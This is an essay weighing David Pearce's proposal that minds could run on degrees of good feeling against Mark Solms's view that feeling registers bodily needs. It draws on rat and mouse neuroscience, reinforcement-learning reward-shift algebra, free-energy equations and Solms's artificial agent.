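# Does a Conscious Agent Need Negative Feeling?

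## What the question asks

Most accounts of the mind hold that the unpleasantness of pain, fear, disgust and grief keeps an animal away from what would injure it and pushes it to fix what has gone wrong. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a mind has to feel bad to do these things. David Pearce, a British philosopher, holds that a mind could guide itself entirely by degrees of good feeling. If he is right, it could be free of misery without becoming stupid or reckless. Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, thinks that feeling exists to register needs, so that drifting away from what the body requires feels bad and returning to it feels good. His team is building an artificial agent on that principle. His view implies that any conscious creature or machine that looks after itself will probably have bad moments.

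### A hand on a hot stove

When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin fire, the signal reaches the spinal cord, and the arm jerks back, often before the person feels anything. This detection and signalling of bodily damage is called nociception, and it can happen without any felt pain. A moment later, the person feels a burning in the palm, with a location and an intensity. The burning is also unpleasant, and this unpleasantness is distinct from the sensation, since people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report pain that does not bother them.

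Unpleasantness is easy to confuse with its causes and effects. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) separates three bad things about a rotten tooth: the decay, the unpleasantness of the ache, and the anxiety or anger that the ache brings on. To show that the unpleasantness is bad in its own right, he imagines a man walking on a beach, waiting for the sunset. In one version, the man steps on a sharp stone. The pain is intense and brief, does no damage and does not upset him, but it distracts him and he misses the sunset. In the other version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much. Bain judges the version with the stone slightly worse for the man, and only the unpleasantness is left to explain the difference.

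Suffering requires more than an unpleasant feeling. In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) holds that a system must meet four conditions to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. It must have states of negative valence, meaning states that feel bad and that it wants to end. Finally, its self-model must be transparent, which in Metzinger's technical sense means that the system does not recognise it as a model. The pain of a burn therefore seems real and the system's own, and the system cannot step back from it at will. Metzinger does not claim that these four conditions together are sufficient for suffering.

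Someone who wanted to build a mind that cannot suffer could remove any one of the four conditions, but the resulting minds would differ greatly. A machine that lacked only transparency might still consciously register its frustrated preferences without identifying with them. Metzinger quotes two researchers, Agarwal and Edelman, who think such a system could avoid bad states much as before, though it would need extra computation. It would not suffer in Metzinger's sense, but it might still have bad feelings. Pearce and Solms disagree about that badness, so the condition that matters here is negative valence.

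### Valence and its zero point

Valence is the goodness or badness of a feeling as it is felt. Hedonic zero is the neutral point between feelings that are good and feelings that are bad. Psychologists have a rough way of seeing all three regions in animals. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, describe a test in which an experimenter runs a liquid straight into a rat's mouth and watches its face. Sugar brings tongue protrusions and paw licking, bitter quinine brings gapes and chin rubs, and water brings little more than plain mouth movements. Very salty water normally makes a rat gape, yet a rat short of salt licks its lips at the same liquid. The valence depends on the state of the body as well as on the taste. (Researchers infer the feeling from the face, of course, and put "liking" and "disgust"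 in quotation marks for that reason.)

The question is whether a conscious mind could manage its affairs without negative valence, meaning that its feelings could never fall below hedonic zero, whatever happened to it. Such a mind would still enjoy some things more than others, and its feelings would rise and fall with events. A person having a good week does not qualify, because that person could still feel terrible tomorrow. The question does not concern a mind with no valence at all, which would find nothing better or worse than anything else. Metzinger describes a being without preferences as resting in "choiceless awareness", indifferent even to its own existence.

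### "Negative" and "necessary"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "negative", which can mean three things. It can describe information about harm, such as that the palm is burning. A smoke alarm carries this kind of information, and nobody thinks it feels pain. The word can also describe a low place in a ranking of outcomes. A diner who prefers the tart to the cake ranks the cake lower but can still find it delicious. A ranking has no zero point to separate good outcomes from bad ones, since adding ten to every score leaves the order unchanged. Finally, the word can describe a state that feels bad. Showing that an agent needs information about harm, or needs to rank harm low, does not show that it needs to feel bad.

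An animal can rank something highly without it feeling good. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) put rats in a chamber with an electrified rod and used laser light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod a few times and then kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a session over three days. Stimulated rats averaged about fourteen, and climbed over a barrier to get more. When the experimenters switched the laser off but left the current on, contacts fell by more than three quarters. There is little reason to think the stimulated rats found the rod pleasant. About 40 per cent of them would not work for the laser alone, yet they sought out the rod almost as keenly as the others.

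Whether a mind can have the information without the feeling in the same way depends partly on what unpleasantness is, which philosophers dispute. Bain defends evaluativism, on which a pain is an experience that represents bodily damage, and its unpleasantness consists in representing that damage as bad for you. If he is right, nobody could have a bodily experience that represents damage as bad for them without it being unpleasant. His main rivals say that a pain is unpleasant because the person desires, for its own sake, that it not occur. On their view, a mind without that desire could feel a burn in full detail and not mind it. Bain's view concerns experiences of the body, not beliefs, and learning from a doctor that you are ill, and that this is bad for you, need not itself hurt. His critics use that case against him, but it also suggests that a mind could register bad news without an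 unpleasant sensation.

"Necessary" can also mean several things. It may mean only that animals evolved to have negative feeling, which hardly anyone disputes. Or it may mean that an agent without bad feelings would perform worse, for example by learning more slowly or injuring itself more often, and tests of actual agents can provide evidence about that. The strongest claim is that no conscious agent of any design could lack negative feeling. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, though finding more animals that suffer could not prove it.

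In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, Metzinger (2015) asked whether any artificial intelligence worth talking about must suffer, or whether suffering is "just a contingent feature of the way evolution made us". By 2021 he thought it conceivable that future systems could represent frustrated preferences without suffering. This is only weak evidence against the claim that suffering is necessary, because people can conceive of many things that turn out to be impossible.

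### One circuit or two

Brains are the place to study how feeling gets its valence, because the only known cases of suffering are biological. A rat's neural wiring can show how evolution arranged this and what might be lost by undoing it, but not what a differently built mind could do.

The central question is whether valence in the brain comes from modules or modes, as Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, put it in the title of a 2019 review. A module is a circuit with one emotional function, so some neurons are dedicated to pleasure and others to dread. A mode is a state that a circuit can enter and leave, so on this view the same neurons may take part in desire at one moment and fear at the next.

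The best-known evidence for modes comes from his own laboratory and concerns the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. Inhibiting a spot near the front of its inner part, the medial shell, makes a rat eat voraciously. Inhibiting a spot near the back makes the rat behave as if something were hunting it. It flings bedding forward with its paws, as rodents do at snakes, and shrieks and tries to escape when a hand touches it. Inhibiting spots in between produces a mixture of eating and fearful behavior.

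In *Nucleus accumbens GABAergic inhibition generates intense eating and fear* (2013), Richard, Plawecki and Berridge tested whether a rat's surroundings could change what a given spot in the medial shell does. They fitted 59 rats with fine tubes leading to different points along the shell. About half the rats received DNQX, which blocks incoming signals carried by glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The others received muscimol, which imitates GABA, the main inhibitory one. Each rat had its drug once and a dummy injection once in each of three rooms: its own dim, quiet home room, an ordinary laboratory, and an unfamiliar room with extra lamps, where Iggy and the Stooges' album *Raw Power* played at 80 to 86 decibels. After each injection, the rat was filmed for an hour with food and bedding, and then an experimenter slowly reached in with a gloved hand.

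The effects of DNQX depended heavily on the room. At home, more than three quarters of the medial shell produced purely appetitive behaviour, compared with 31 per cent in the loud room. The zone that produced defensive bedding-flinging covered more than 55 per cent of sites in the loud room, over four times its extent at home. At some sites, the same dose in the same rat caused eating in one room and fear in another.

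Muscimol's effects, by contrast, depended on where in the shell the drug went and barely changed between rooms. The home room nearly stopped the bedding-flinging, but rats injected near the back still shrieked and tried to flee from the hand. Richard and colleagues suspect that the dim light hid the things rats usually throw bedding at.

These experiments are better evidence about motivation than about *feeling*. DNQX, the drug whose effects flip, changes eating and fear but not the rat's facial reactions to tastes. Castro and colleagues report that it neither increases "liking" reactions at the front of the shell nor produces "disgust" at the back. Muscimol does both, but its effects don't flip. So the flip from appetite to fear is good evidence that motivation has modes, but the evidence from facial reactions leaves open whether felt goodness and felt badness share neurons in the same way.

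The rear half of the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure, affects both "liking" and "disgust". Stimulating opioid receptors there makes rats show more "liking" for sugar, and damaging or silencing the area makes them gape at sugar in "disgust". Yet orexin, a chemical messenger involved in hunger, raises "liking" for sugar in the same area without changing the "disgust" that quinine produces, so positive reactions can evidently change without a change in negative ones.

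More recent work has found cells that look much like modules. In *Distinct ventral tegmental area neuronal ensembles are indispensable for reward-driven approach*, Koutlas, Patrikiou and colleagues (2025) studied the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that sends dopamine to the accumbens. In male mice, they tagged the neurons that became active after an opioid injection (the opioid set) and those that became active after an encounter with an aggressive mouse (the stress set). Each set made up roughly a tenth of the region's neurons. The two sets were intermingled and used much the same transmitters, but they contained mostly different cells. Food activated the opioid set, and foot shocks strongly activated the stress set. Silencing the stress set alone abolished the effects of the aggressive encounter on approach and avoidance.

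Other parts of the brain may not represent good and bad as such. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (Mohanta and Tye, 2025), a commentary on recordings from the hippocampus, argues that some regions, including the amygdala, reduce many kinds of stimulus to a common code for good or bad. Mohanta and Tye think that most of the tissue involved in valence instead links a particular stimulus directly to a particular response. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction*, a review from May 2026, describes the circuits for reward and threat as partially overlapping. It seems most likely that the brain uses modules in some places and modes in others.

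If negative feeling has its own neurons, someone could in principle silence them and leave the rest, but the mice in the Utrecht experiment of Koutlas and colleagues lost their avoidance too. Positive feeling might also change. In *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, Hagihara and Lüthi (2024) found two clusters of amygdala cells that respond in opposite ways to good and bad stimuli and inhibit each other, so removing one would also remove a source of inhibition on the other.

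If bad feeling is one mode of neurons that also produce good feeling, destroying those neurons would remove both. The better plan would be to stop the circuit from entering the bad mode, which may be feasible. In the DNQX experiments, eating depended on D1 dopamine receptors, while fear depended on both D1 and D2 receptors. Blocking D2 could therefore prevent the fear and spare the eating, even though both came from the same piece of tissue.

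Pain research has already come close to a selective removal of this kind. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024) reports that in mice with nerve injuries, morphine reduced the behaviour that goes with pain's unpleasantness but left reflexes and the detection of stimuli intact. The researchers then reproduced morphine's pain relief with a gene therapy that quiets opioid-sensitive neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how much pain bothers an animal. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and Penn Medicine compared the treatment to a volume knob that turns down only pain. Patients with chronic pain want this kind of relief, since their pain often warns of nothing. A fresh burn is a harder case because, although a reflex will get a paw off a hot plate, something else has to keep the animal from stepping back onto it and make it favour the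 injured foot while it heals.

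## David Pearce's proposal that degrees of good feeling could replace pain

David Pearce thinks that a drop from one good feeling to a lesser one could protect a burnt hand as well as pain does. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, a collection of his replies to readers and critics, Pearce (2025) accepts that any replacement for pain must keep its signalling function. He wants feelings that still fall when something goes wrong but never fall below hedonic zero, the neutral point between good and bad feeling. He calls this "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". If human feelings now run from −10 to +10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from +70 to +100. Touching a hot stove would make them feel somewhat less wonderful, and they would pull away to feel better again.

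Pearce proposes that the difference between two feelings guides behaviour, whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. He compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but stays pleasant throughout. The dips still guide the partners, because each moves towards what feels better. This is a good example of degrees of pleasure guiding behaviour, but only in a safe setting. The lovers can still feel pain, and a bad cramp would stop them.

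Pearce proposes varying degrees of good feeling rather than constant ecstasy. He compares a person's usual level of happiness to a thermostat that can be set high or low, and says that "uniform and unvarying happiness" impedes learning. Someone who felt equally good whatever happened would have no felt reason to take their hand off a hot stove. As evidence that people can function well with a high setting, he points to unusually happy people such as Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety.

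Pearce's second option is to give the warning role to devices that feel nothing. An implant could detect damage and move the hand, much as a spinal reflex does now. If machines did all such work, feeling could stay constant, but Pearce considers that more radical than what he recommends. A device that only gives a warning still needs a wearer who cares about the warning, so such devices may have to be combined with degrees of good feeling.

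### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning offers a way to check the part of Pearce's claim that concerns guidance. In this branch of computer science, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to act so as to accumulate as much as it can. The number is the reward, and nobody has to suppose that the agent feels it. (Pearce thinks that digital computers cannot be conscious at all, so he would not mistake a well-rewarded program for a happy one.)

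The agent judges a course of action by the sum of the rewards it expects, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If the task never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward increases the sum by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the value of every state rises equally and the best policy does not change.

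Suppose a burn gives a reward of −10, an uneventful moment 0 and a meal +5. Adding 11 to each turns these into 1, 11 and 16. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, every value rises by 110. No reward is now below zero, but the agent avoids burns as strongly as before, because a burn still gives 10 less than an uneventful moment. For endless tasks, then, Pearce is right that an agent needs differences between rewards to guide it, but not negative rewards.

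The result doesn't hold when the agent can end the task. For example, a maze might give a reward of −1 per step and have an exit three steps away, with no rewards after it. Leaving is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81, or −2.71, while wandering forever is worth −10, so the agent leaves. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step gives +1. Leaving is now worth 2.71 and wandering forever is worth 10, so the agent stays.

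The designer can repair this by crediting the exit with 20, which is what an extra 2 at every later step would have been worth. Discounted over three steps, the credit comes to 14.58, so leaving is worth 17.29, which is 7.29 more than wandering, as in the original maze. If bad situations become pleasant, something more pleasant has to follow them. In Pearce's world it would, because life outside the maze would be good too. But if the agent receives nothing after it finishes, having only positive rewards gives it a reason to put off finishing that the original agent did not have.

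A shift can also change how an agent explores while it is still learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave some simulated agents an aspiration level and subtracted it from every reward, a constant downward shift. In one demonstration, an agent started at one end of a row of four states, with food worth 1 at the other end and nothing in between. Its aspiration level was 0.95, so each empty state gave it −0.95. The agent came to value the states it had visited below zero, the value it still gave to untried states, and it soon reached the food.

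If the aspiration level is −0.1 instead, an empty state gives a reward of 0.1. Dubey and colleagues say that such an agent would keep returning to the empty states it knew and would probably never find the food. In the interview *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) concedes that a human civilisation without suffering might similarly get stuck in a life that is merely wonderful when a sublime one was available.

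The downward shift also helped in a larger world, a seven-by-seven grid with walls, poison and traps. Agents that compared rewards with an aspiration level of 0.9 collected an average of 2,097 units of reward in 2,500 steps, while agents using the plain rewards collected 1,322.

In a sense, dissatisfaction does make agents better explorers, but the benefit doesn't depend on negative rewards. It comes from the gap between what an agent receives and its starting guess, which here was zero. If the designer raises every reward by c and every starting guess by c/(1 − γ), the agent makes the same choices in the same order as it would have without the shift. An agent that gets only positive rewards will explore just as well, provided that it begins by expecting even more, because it keeps moving on when familiar places fall short of its expectations.

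### Level or error

This falling short is the basis of the main objection to Pearce. After each action, a typical agent calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent gave to the state it was in, r is the reward it got, and V(s′) is the value of the state it reached. The agent raises its estimate when the error is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and lowers it when the error is negative. Adding c to every reward raises each value the agent learns by c/(1 − γ). Once the agent has learned the new values, the error changes by c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ), which is zero.

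In the burn example, an agent expecting an uneventful life values its state at 0, so an unexpected burn that leaves its prospects unchanged produces an error of −10. After the shift, the agent values the same state at 110 and the burn's reward is 1. The error is 1 + 99 − 110, which is still −10.

The shift therefore removes every negative reward but no negative errors. If valence follows the level of reward, the shifted agent never feels bad. If valence follows the error, the burn feels as bad as before, and the agent gains only a pleasant period at the start, while its expectations adjust to the higher rewards. Worse for Pearce, once an agent's expectations are accurate, its errors average zero, so if chance affects its rewards at all, some errors must be negative. On the error view, an agent could permanently avoid bad feeling only if nothing ever surprised it or if it never learned how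 good its life was.

One reason to take the error view seriously is that midbrain dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse, which closely matches δ. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) reasons that if a learning program has experiences, and its errors play the role that dopamine plays in a brain, then its positive errors might feel like the human states that go with raised dopamine. Thomas, a computer scientist, presents this as speculation.

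Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, goes much further and holds that valence is prediction error relative to a goal. A learner needs to register whether an outcome moved it towards or away from its goal. Felt valence has the same structure, since it is positive or negative and comes in degrees, and it plays the same part in changing behaviour. Berg argues that the best explanation for these similarities is that valence and prediction error are the same thing, just as heat is molecular motion.

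I don't think the argument succeeds.

The sign of an error determines which way a learner adjusts, but neither direction has to feel bad. Berg also admits that the formula handles one case badly. An agent that expects a large penalty and receives it still feels bad, although its prediction error is close to zero. Berg's explanation is that the penalty thwarts a goal. If so, the feeling depends on how high the goal is set as well as on the surprise, and Pearce could ask why a mind's goals must be set so high that ordinary mishaps fall short of them.

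Other evidence counts against a pure error view. Berg recounts that rats without dopamine lose the motivation to approach food, but their "liking" reactions to tastes stay largely intact, so dopamine, the brain's best-known error signal, is apparently not what makes sugar pleasant. Human happiness also seems to depend on several things. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, reproduce a formula that Rutledge and colleagues fitted to people's reported happiness during an economic game. The formula adds a constant to weighted sums of recent earnings, expectations and prediction errors.

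Pearce's proposal could fit this formula. If the constant were high enough, a disappointment would lower a person's happiness without taking it below zero. But the formula describes people as they are, so we can't tell from it whether anyone could raise the constant that far while the other weights stayed the same.

### Whether a dip has to hurt

Critics often tell Pearce that people judge their feelings by contrast, so +70 would come to feel terrible to anyone used to +100. He replies that a dip can serve the same function as disappointment without feeling like it. People with severe chronic depression suffer without any joy to compare it with, he points out, and he sees no reason why happiness should need misery for comparison. He adds that a range from +70 to +100 would allow more contrast than ours, since it spans 30 points rather than 20. The depression example shows that a feeling can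 stay on one side of zero for a very long time, but it doesn't show that the person would continue to function well, which is the harder part of his claim.

Habituation raises a related problem, because it seems useful. Dubey and colleagues tested agents in a grid where the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Some agents habituated by subtracting their current expectation from each reward, so a familiar success counted for less. Agents using plain rewards collected an average of 840 units, while those that only habituated collected 1,483. Agents that only compared rewards with an aspiration level collected 2,669, and those that did both collected 2,846. In a simpler version of the task, the agent using plain rewards kept overvaluing the old food site long after the food had gone.

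Dubey and colleagues treat the adjusted reward as the agent's happiness, and by that measure the faster learners were less happy. Pearce would keep habituation but raise the level around which it works. This is possible in the model, but habituation can cancel most of the increase. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent subtracts nine-tenths of its expectation, the setting that worked best for habituation alone when the food moved. Adding 10 to every adjusted reward eventually raises the agent's expectations by 10. The agent then subtracts an extra 9, so it ends up only 1 better off. A large enough constant would still keep every adjusted reward above zero without changing the agent's final policy.

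A more basic difficulty comes from functionalism, the theory that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in a system. If that is right, an agent that works exactly as it did before a shift also feels the same, and the designer has only relabelled its pain. For a dip not to hurt, it would have to work differently from pain, perhaps by taking up less attention or by coming without the desperate urge to make it stop. The algebra no longer guarantees that such an agent would protect itself equally well, so someone would have to build one to find out.

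### Simulated agents that meet harm

Gao and Edelman ran a relevant experiment, although they were not testing Pearce's proposal. They had 400 simulated agents search for food on a 200-by-200 map. Each agent had a momentary well-being, which rose when it ate, and a longer-term well-being, which depended on the recent average and on recent rises and falls. When an agent's motivation, a mixture of the two, exceeded its usual level, it went farther afield. At the end of each generation, the half that had gathered the most food, after subtracting a penalty for their actions, produced offspring with the same traits.

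In one experiment, half of the agents gave rises four times as much weight as falls, and the other half did the reverse. Gao and Edelman ran the contest ten times in each of four environments, which differed in how much food there was and how it was scattered. The agents that gave more weight to rises did better in all four. Then they added poison, which made up 70 per cent of the items on the map and cost an agent one unit of fitness each time it ate some. Now the agents that gave more weight to falls did better in all four. With only 10 per cent poison, the results looked much as they had without any. (The paper's captions give the winners of both experiments the same weights, and its text reverses an inequality, but its list of findings states the directions plainly.)

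Sensitivity to things getting worse helps when the world is dangerous enough. That is some evidence against a mind that hardly notices its losses, but Pearce doesn't want such a mind. An agent can still give a fall from +100 to +70 as much weight as it likes. Adding a constant to these foragers' momentary well-being would raise their motivation and their threshold for venturing out by the same amount, so they would behave as before. The foragers also cannot learn within a lifetime, and Gao and Edelman call them "obviously devoid" of subjective experience.

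A more recent experiment comes closer to the case of the burnt hand. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) compares three versions of a simple agent that plans by simulating the results of its actions. The first was a plain network. The second added a feedback loop that kept a sensation going after its cause had gone. The third also had an affect system with two variables, "arousal" and "valence", the second of which measured how close a simulated bodily budget was to its set level. Sanyal forced each agent into contact with a hazard for one step, removed the hazard, put the agent back in a safe place and recorded what it planned to do over the next 200 steps.

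The third version, which had affect, kept planning cautious turns for about 90 steps, while the other two stopped after 5. Persistence of the sensation can't explain the difference, because the second version kept a stronger trace of the harm than the third (0.24 against 0.15) and still went back to normal almost at once. When crossing a hazardous grid, the third version reached its goal in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for the second and 50 per cent for the first.

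This result does not prove that an agent needs to feel bad to stay careful. Sanyal does not claim that any of the agents is conscious, and wrote much of the caution in by hand, including a penalty on moving forward when arousal is high. The agent needed harm to have a lasting effect on its choice of actions, but nothing in the test required that effect to be negative. In a separate test, the agent favoured a scenic route with a predicted valence of 0.91 over a dull one at 0.88, both positive. The planner adds valence to the score of each possible action, so raising every valence by the same amount would not change its choices.

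## Mark Solms's account of feeling and his artificial agent

Sanyal's third agent stayed cautious partly because it tracked how far a simulated bodily budget had drifted from its set level. Mark Solms thinks that animals feel for much the same reason. In his book *The Hidden Spring* (2021) and related papers, he argues that a creature with several needs uses feeling to judge how well it is coping when its reflexes and habits aren't enough. On this account, good and bad feeling are opposite directions of the same change, so it is hard to keep one without the other.

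Most neuroscientists place conscious experience in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but Solms begins his case by placing its source in the upper brainstem. In PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), an interview for a podcast on machine consciousness, he points out that damage to just two cubic millimetres of this region can put a person in a coma. Losing the cortex doesn't have that effect. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) quotes the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who spent a week with five families whose children were born without a functioning cortex. The children giggled, cried, arched their backs in aversion and had favourite toys and tunes.

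The comas show only that consciousness depends on the brainstem, not that the brainstem produces it. The children are better evidence, though Solms admits that a sceptic could call their reactions reflexes. *Mark Solms' theory of consciousness*, a blog review of the book, calls this a minority view and criticises Solms for hardly engaging with the reasons for the usual one. But Solms's account of what feeling does could still be right even if he is wrong about which part of the brain produces it.

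### Needs that don't add up

Automatic breathing normally keeps a mammal's blood gases in balance, but it fails in a burning building because the air has changed. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that animals without feeling would then have to act more or less at random, and only the lucky ones would survive. An animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether a change of direction is helping before it is too late.

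The animal also has to keep track of each need separately. If it added eight out of ten for overheating to eight out of ten for suffocation, it could lower the total by moving away from a fire and still run out of oxygen. Solms and colleagues think this may be why hunger, thirst and suffocation feel different in kind. An animal can't attend to every need at once, so it feels the one that matters most in the circumstances. For example, someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, unless the need becomes acute.

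This argument supports separate feelings better than it supports bad ones. Three needs could each have a scale running from +70 to +100, as Pearce would like, and the scales would be just as separate. Solms and colleagues also argue that swapping one person's red for another's green would not affect behaviour, whereas swapping pleasure for pain would lead people to make fatal choices. But Pearce wants to raise both, not swap them. If Solms's theory rules out Pearce's proposal, it must be because of what Solms thinks good and bad feeling are.

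### Feeling as a change in confidence

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, propose that moving away from a settling point feels bad and returning to it feels good. For human body temperature, the settling point is a range from 36.5 to 37.5 °C. At the settling point there is no feeling, because there is nothing left to do. Someone who comes in from the snow enjoys warming up and then stops noticing their temperature.

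Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, is known for the free energy principle, on which living things survive by keeping their sensations close to what their internal models predict. A settling point counts as a prediction that the body will be at that level. Free energy measures how badly the predictions are doing, and for a single signal it is

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

Here e is the prediction error and ω is the precision, or the system's confidence in the signal. The first term makes confident mistakes costly, and the second makes it costly to have no confidence in anything. A system can lower F by acting, by changing its model, or by adjusting its confidence according to

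dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

Solms and Friston identify feeling with this last adjustment. Rising precision means that things are turning out as expected, which feels good, and falling precision feels bad.

Suppose precision is 1. An error of 0.5 changes precision at a rate of ½(1 − 0.25), or +0.375, which is pleasant. An error of 2 changes it at a rate of ½(1 − 4), or −1.5, which is unpleasant. An error of 1 leaves it unchanged.

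If the error stays at 2, precision falls to 0.25 and stops there, because 1/ω is now 4 and the two terms cancel. The bad feeling then stops too. If the error drops to 1, precision rises at a rate of 1.5, so an error that caused no feeling before now brings great relief. The equation describes relief well but chronic pain badly. People who have had the same backache for years are no longer surprised by it, but it still hurts. Solms holds that the error persists because the body cannot give up its settling points, but in the equation a constant error eventually stops changing precision and so causes no feeling.

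Squaring the error causes another difficulty, since a pleasant surprise then counts the same as a nasty one. Solms can partly answer this because the errors that matter most to him concern bodily needs, and an unexpected meal brings a hungry animal closer to its settling point.

### Whether pleasure could continue without falls

Solms doesn't say whether a mind of this kind could have only good feelings, but the equation suggests that it couldn't for long. Suppose the error is always at least, say, 0.5. Precision that starts at 1 can then rise no higher than 4, where an error of 0.5 stops raising it. The mind can therefore enjoy at most three units of improvement, whether quickly or slowly. After that, it feels nothing unless its precision falls, which is unpleasant, and then recovers, which is pleasant.

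Even with all error removed, pleasure fades towards zero, though it never reaches it. Solms and Friston call this error-free state "Nirvana", a term they take from Freud, and note that precision would become infinitely high. With e at zero, the equation becomes dω/dt = 1/(2ω), so precision that starts at 1 grows as √(1 + t). Pleasure falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 by time 99. Solms adds that no real biological system can reach Nirvana, because things inside and outside it keep changing.

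If this is right, Pearce's proposal fails for the same reason it fails on the error view, because raising every level by a constant does not alter the changes in level. It would not help him if feeling depended instead on the distance from a settling point, because the best possible distance is zero, where Solms and Friston say there is no feeling.

Pearce could respond by having automatic processes correct the falls before anyone feels them. Solms accepts that much of the nervous system already works this way, as in the regulation of blood pressure. An engineer might let unfelt processes handle any decline and reserve feeling for recovery. The agent could still choose between actions, since helpful ones would feel good and the rest would feel like nothing. But a stable situation and a rapidly worsening one would feel the same, so an unfelt alarm would have to detect the difference and interrupt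 the agent when necessary. The alarm would have to work in unfamiliar situations, where Solms thinks automatic responses fail and feeling is needed.

In 2019, Solms conceded that non-conscious processes could conceivably do this job "if evolution had found another way". He compared feeling to legs, which are not the only possible way to move around. In the 2026 paper, Solms and colleagues make a stronger claim about a system that infers its own needs, distinguishes them by kind and prioritizes some of them. They write that "there must be something it is like to be such a system", though elsewhere in the paper they say only that their agent "could have subjective experiences". The stronger claim is compatible with the 2019 concession if other designs could do the same job without feeling but this one could not. So Solms's theory doesn't exclude a mind that feels its recoveries but handles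 its falls without feeling them, though he hasn't described a design for one.

A related model fits Pearce's view better. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) model an agent that infers its valence from the expected level of precision of its action model, roughly its confidence that its way of choosing actions works. A separate quantity, "affective charge", tracks changes in that confidence. They tested a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, where it had to learn the context and then cope with a reversal.

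An agent of this kind could stay in a good state as long as it stayed confident, and a small setback might lower its confidence without making it feel bad. It would still need to lose confidence after a reversal, or it would carry on with a plan that no longer worked. Whether that loss would have to feel bad depends on where hedonic zero, the point between good and bad feeling, lies on the scale of confidence.

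By contrast, Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence purely as change in free energy, positive when it is falling and negative when it is rising. Negative valence makes the agent learn faster. Permanent good feeling would require free energy to keep falling. All these theorists define valence using much the same mathematics, but whether a mind could have only good feelings depends on which definition is right. Hesp and colleagues propose to test their definition by fitting it to behaviour and brain responses.

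### An agent with three needs

Solms's team at the University of Cape Town is building an artificial agent to test his theory. He told PRISM that if they fail to build one that feels, the theory is wrong. The agent lives in a virtual grid, where it must find resources to satisfy three needs. The grid passes through four seasons, which change where the resources are and how the agent can use them. The agent can climb a hill to see which season it is. The team is also making a virtual-reality version of this world for human volunteers, who can describe how they feel as they move through it.

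The agent has no direct access to the true state of the world or of its own body. A Markov blanket separates it from both. This is a boundary through which all influence in either direction must pass, implemented here as an interface in the program. Simulators track the true state of the body and surroundings, and at each step they send the agent a limited set of observations. The agent sends back an action. Because its body is also outside the blanket, the agent has to infer how hungry it is, so to speak, and it can be wrong.

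At each step, the agent decides which need is most pressing, given its other needs and what the surroundings offer. It chooses the plan that makes it most confident of surviving and adjusts the plan if the results differ from what it expected. Fixed routines deal with the other needs in the meantime. Solms and colleagues write that when the agent makes a wrong inference about its needs, it moves towards its own oblivion, "which is registered in the form of distressing feelings". This assumes that the agent feels, which they treat as an open question in the rest of the paper, where they ask how anyone could know.

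It is also doubtful that the agent has needs in the relevant sense. When it runs out of virtual fuel, that run of the program ends, and a researcher can start another. Solms and colleagues cite Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who doubts that computation alone produces consciousness, as accepting that physical robots could have real, non-biological needs for energy and structural integrity. Their present agent has no physical body, although Solms intends to put the design into a robot later. In a review of *The Hidden Spring*, Seth had praised the book for linking consciousness to "our nature as flesh-and-blood living creatures". On that view, a virtual agent is unlikely to have feelings.

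### Looking for feeling in a fish and a program

The agent can't talk, so the team needs some other evidence that it feels. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose hedonic place preference as the most convincing single test. An animal that gets food in one part of a tank will spend more time there, which instinct and conditioning can explain. Zebrafish also come to prefer places where they have received drugs such as cocaine or morphine. These drugs don't feed the fish, and they didn't evolve to seek cocaine, so they probably go back because they like or want how the drugs feel.

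The artificial agent's equivalent of cocaine is a set of sensory signals that used to lead reliably to a preferred state but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will infer from these signals that it can satisfy a need, and will keep returning to them until the unmet need grows large enough to override them. They do not report a test of this prediction.

Solms and colleagues also say that passing the test would not prove that the agent feels. A "zombie", meaning a system with no experience, could pass if a faulty sensor registered the cocaine as nutritious. It would keep going back and soon run out of fuel. They therefore put more weight on the mechanism than on the behaviour, which they think is evidence of feeling only if it comes from a system that is uncertain about its own needs and uses that uncertainty to choose.

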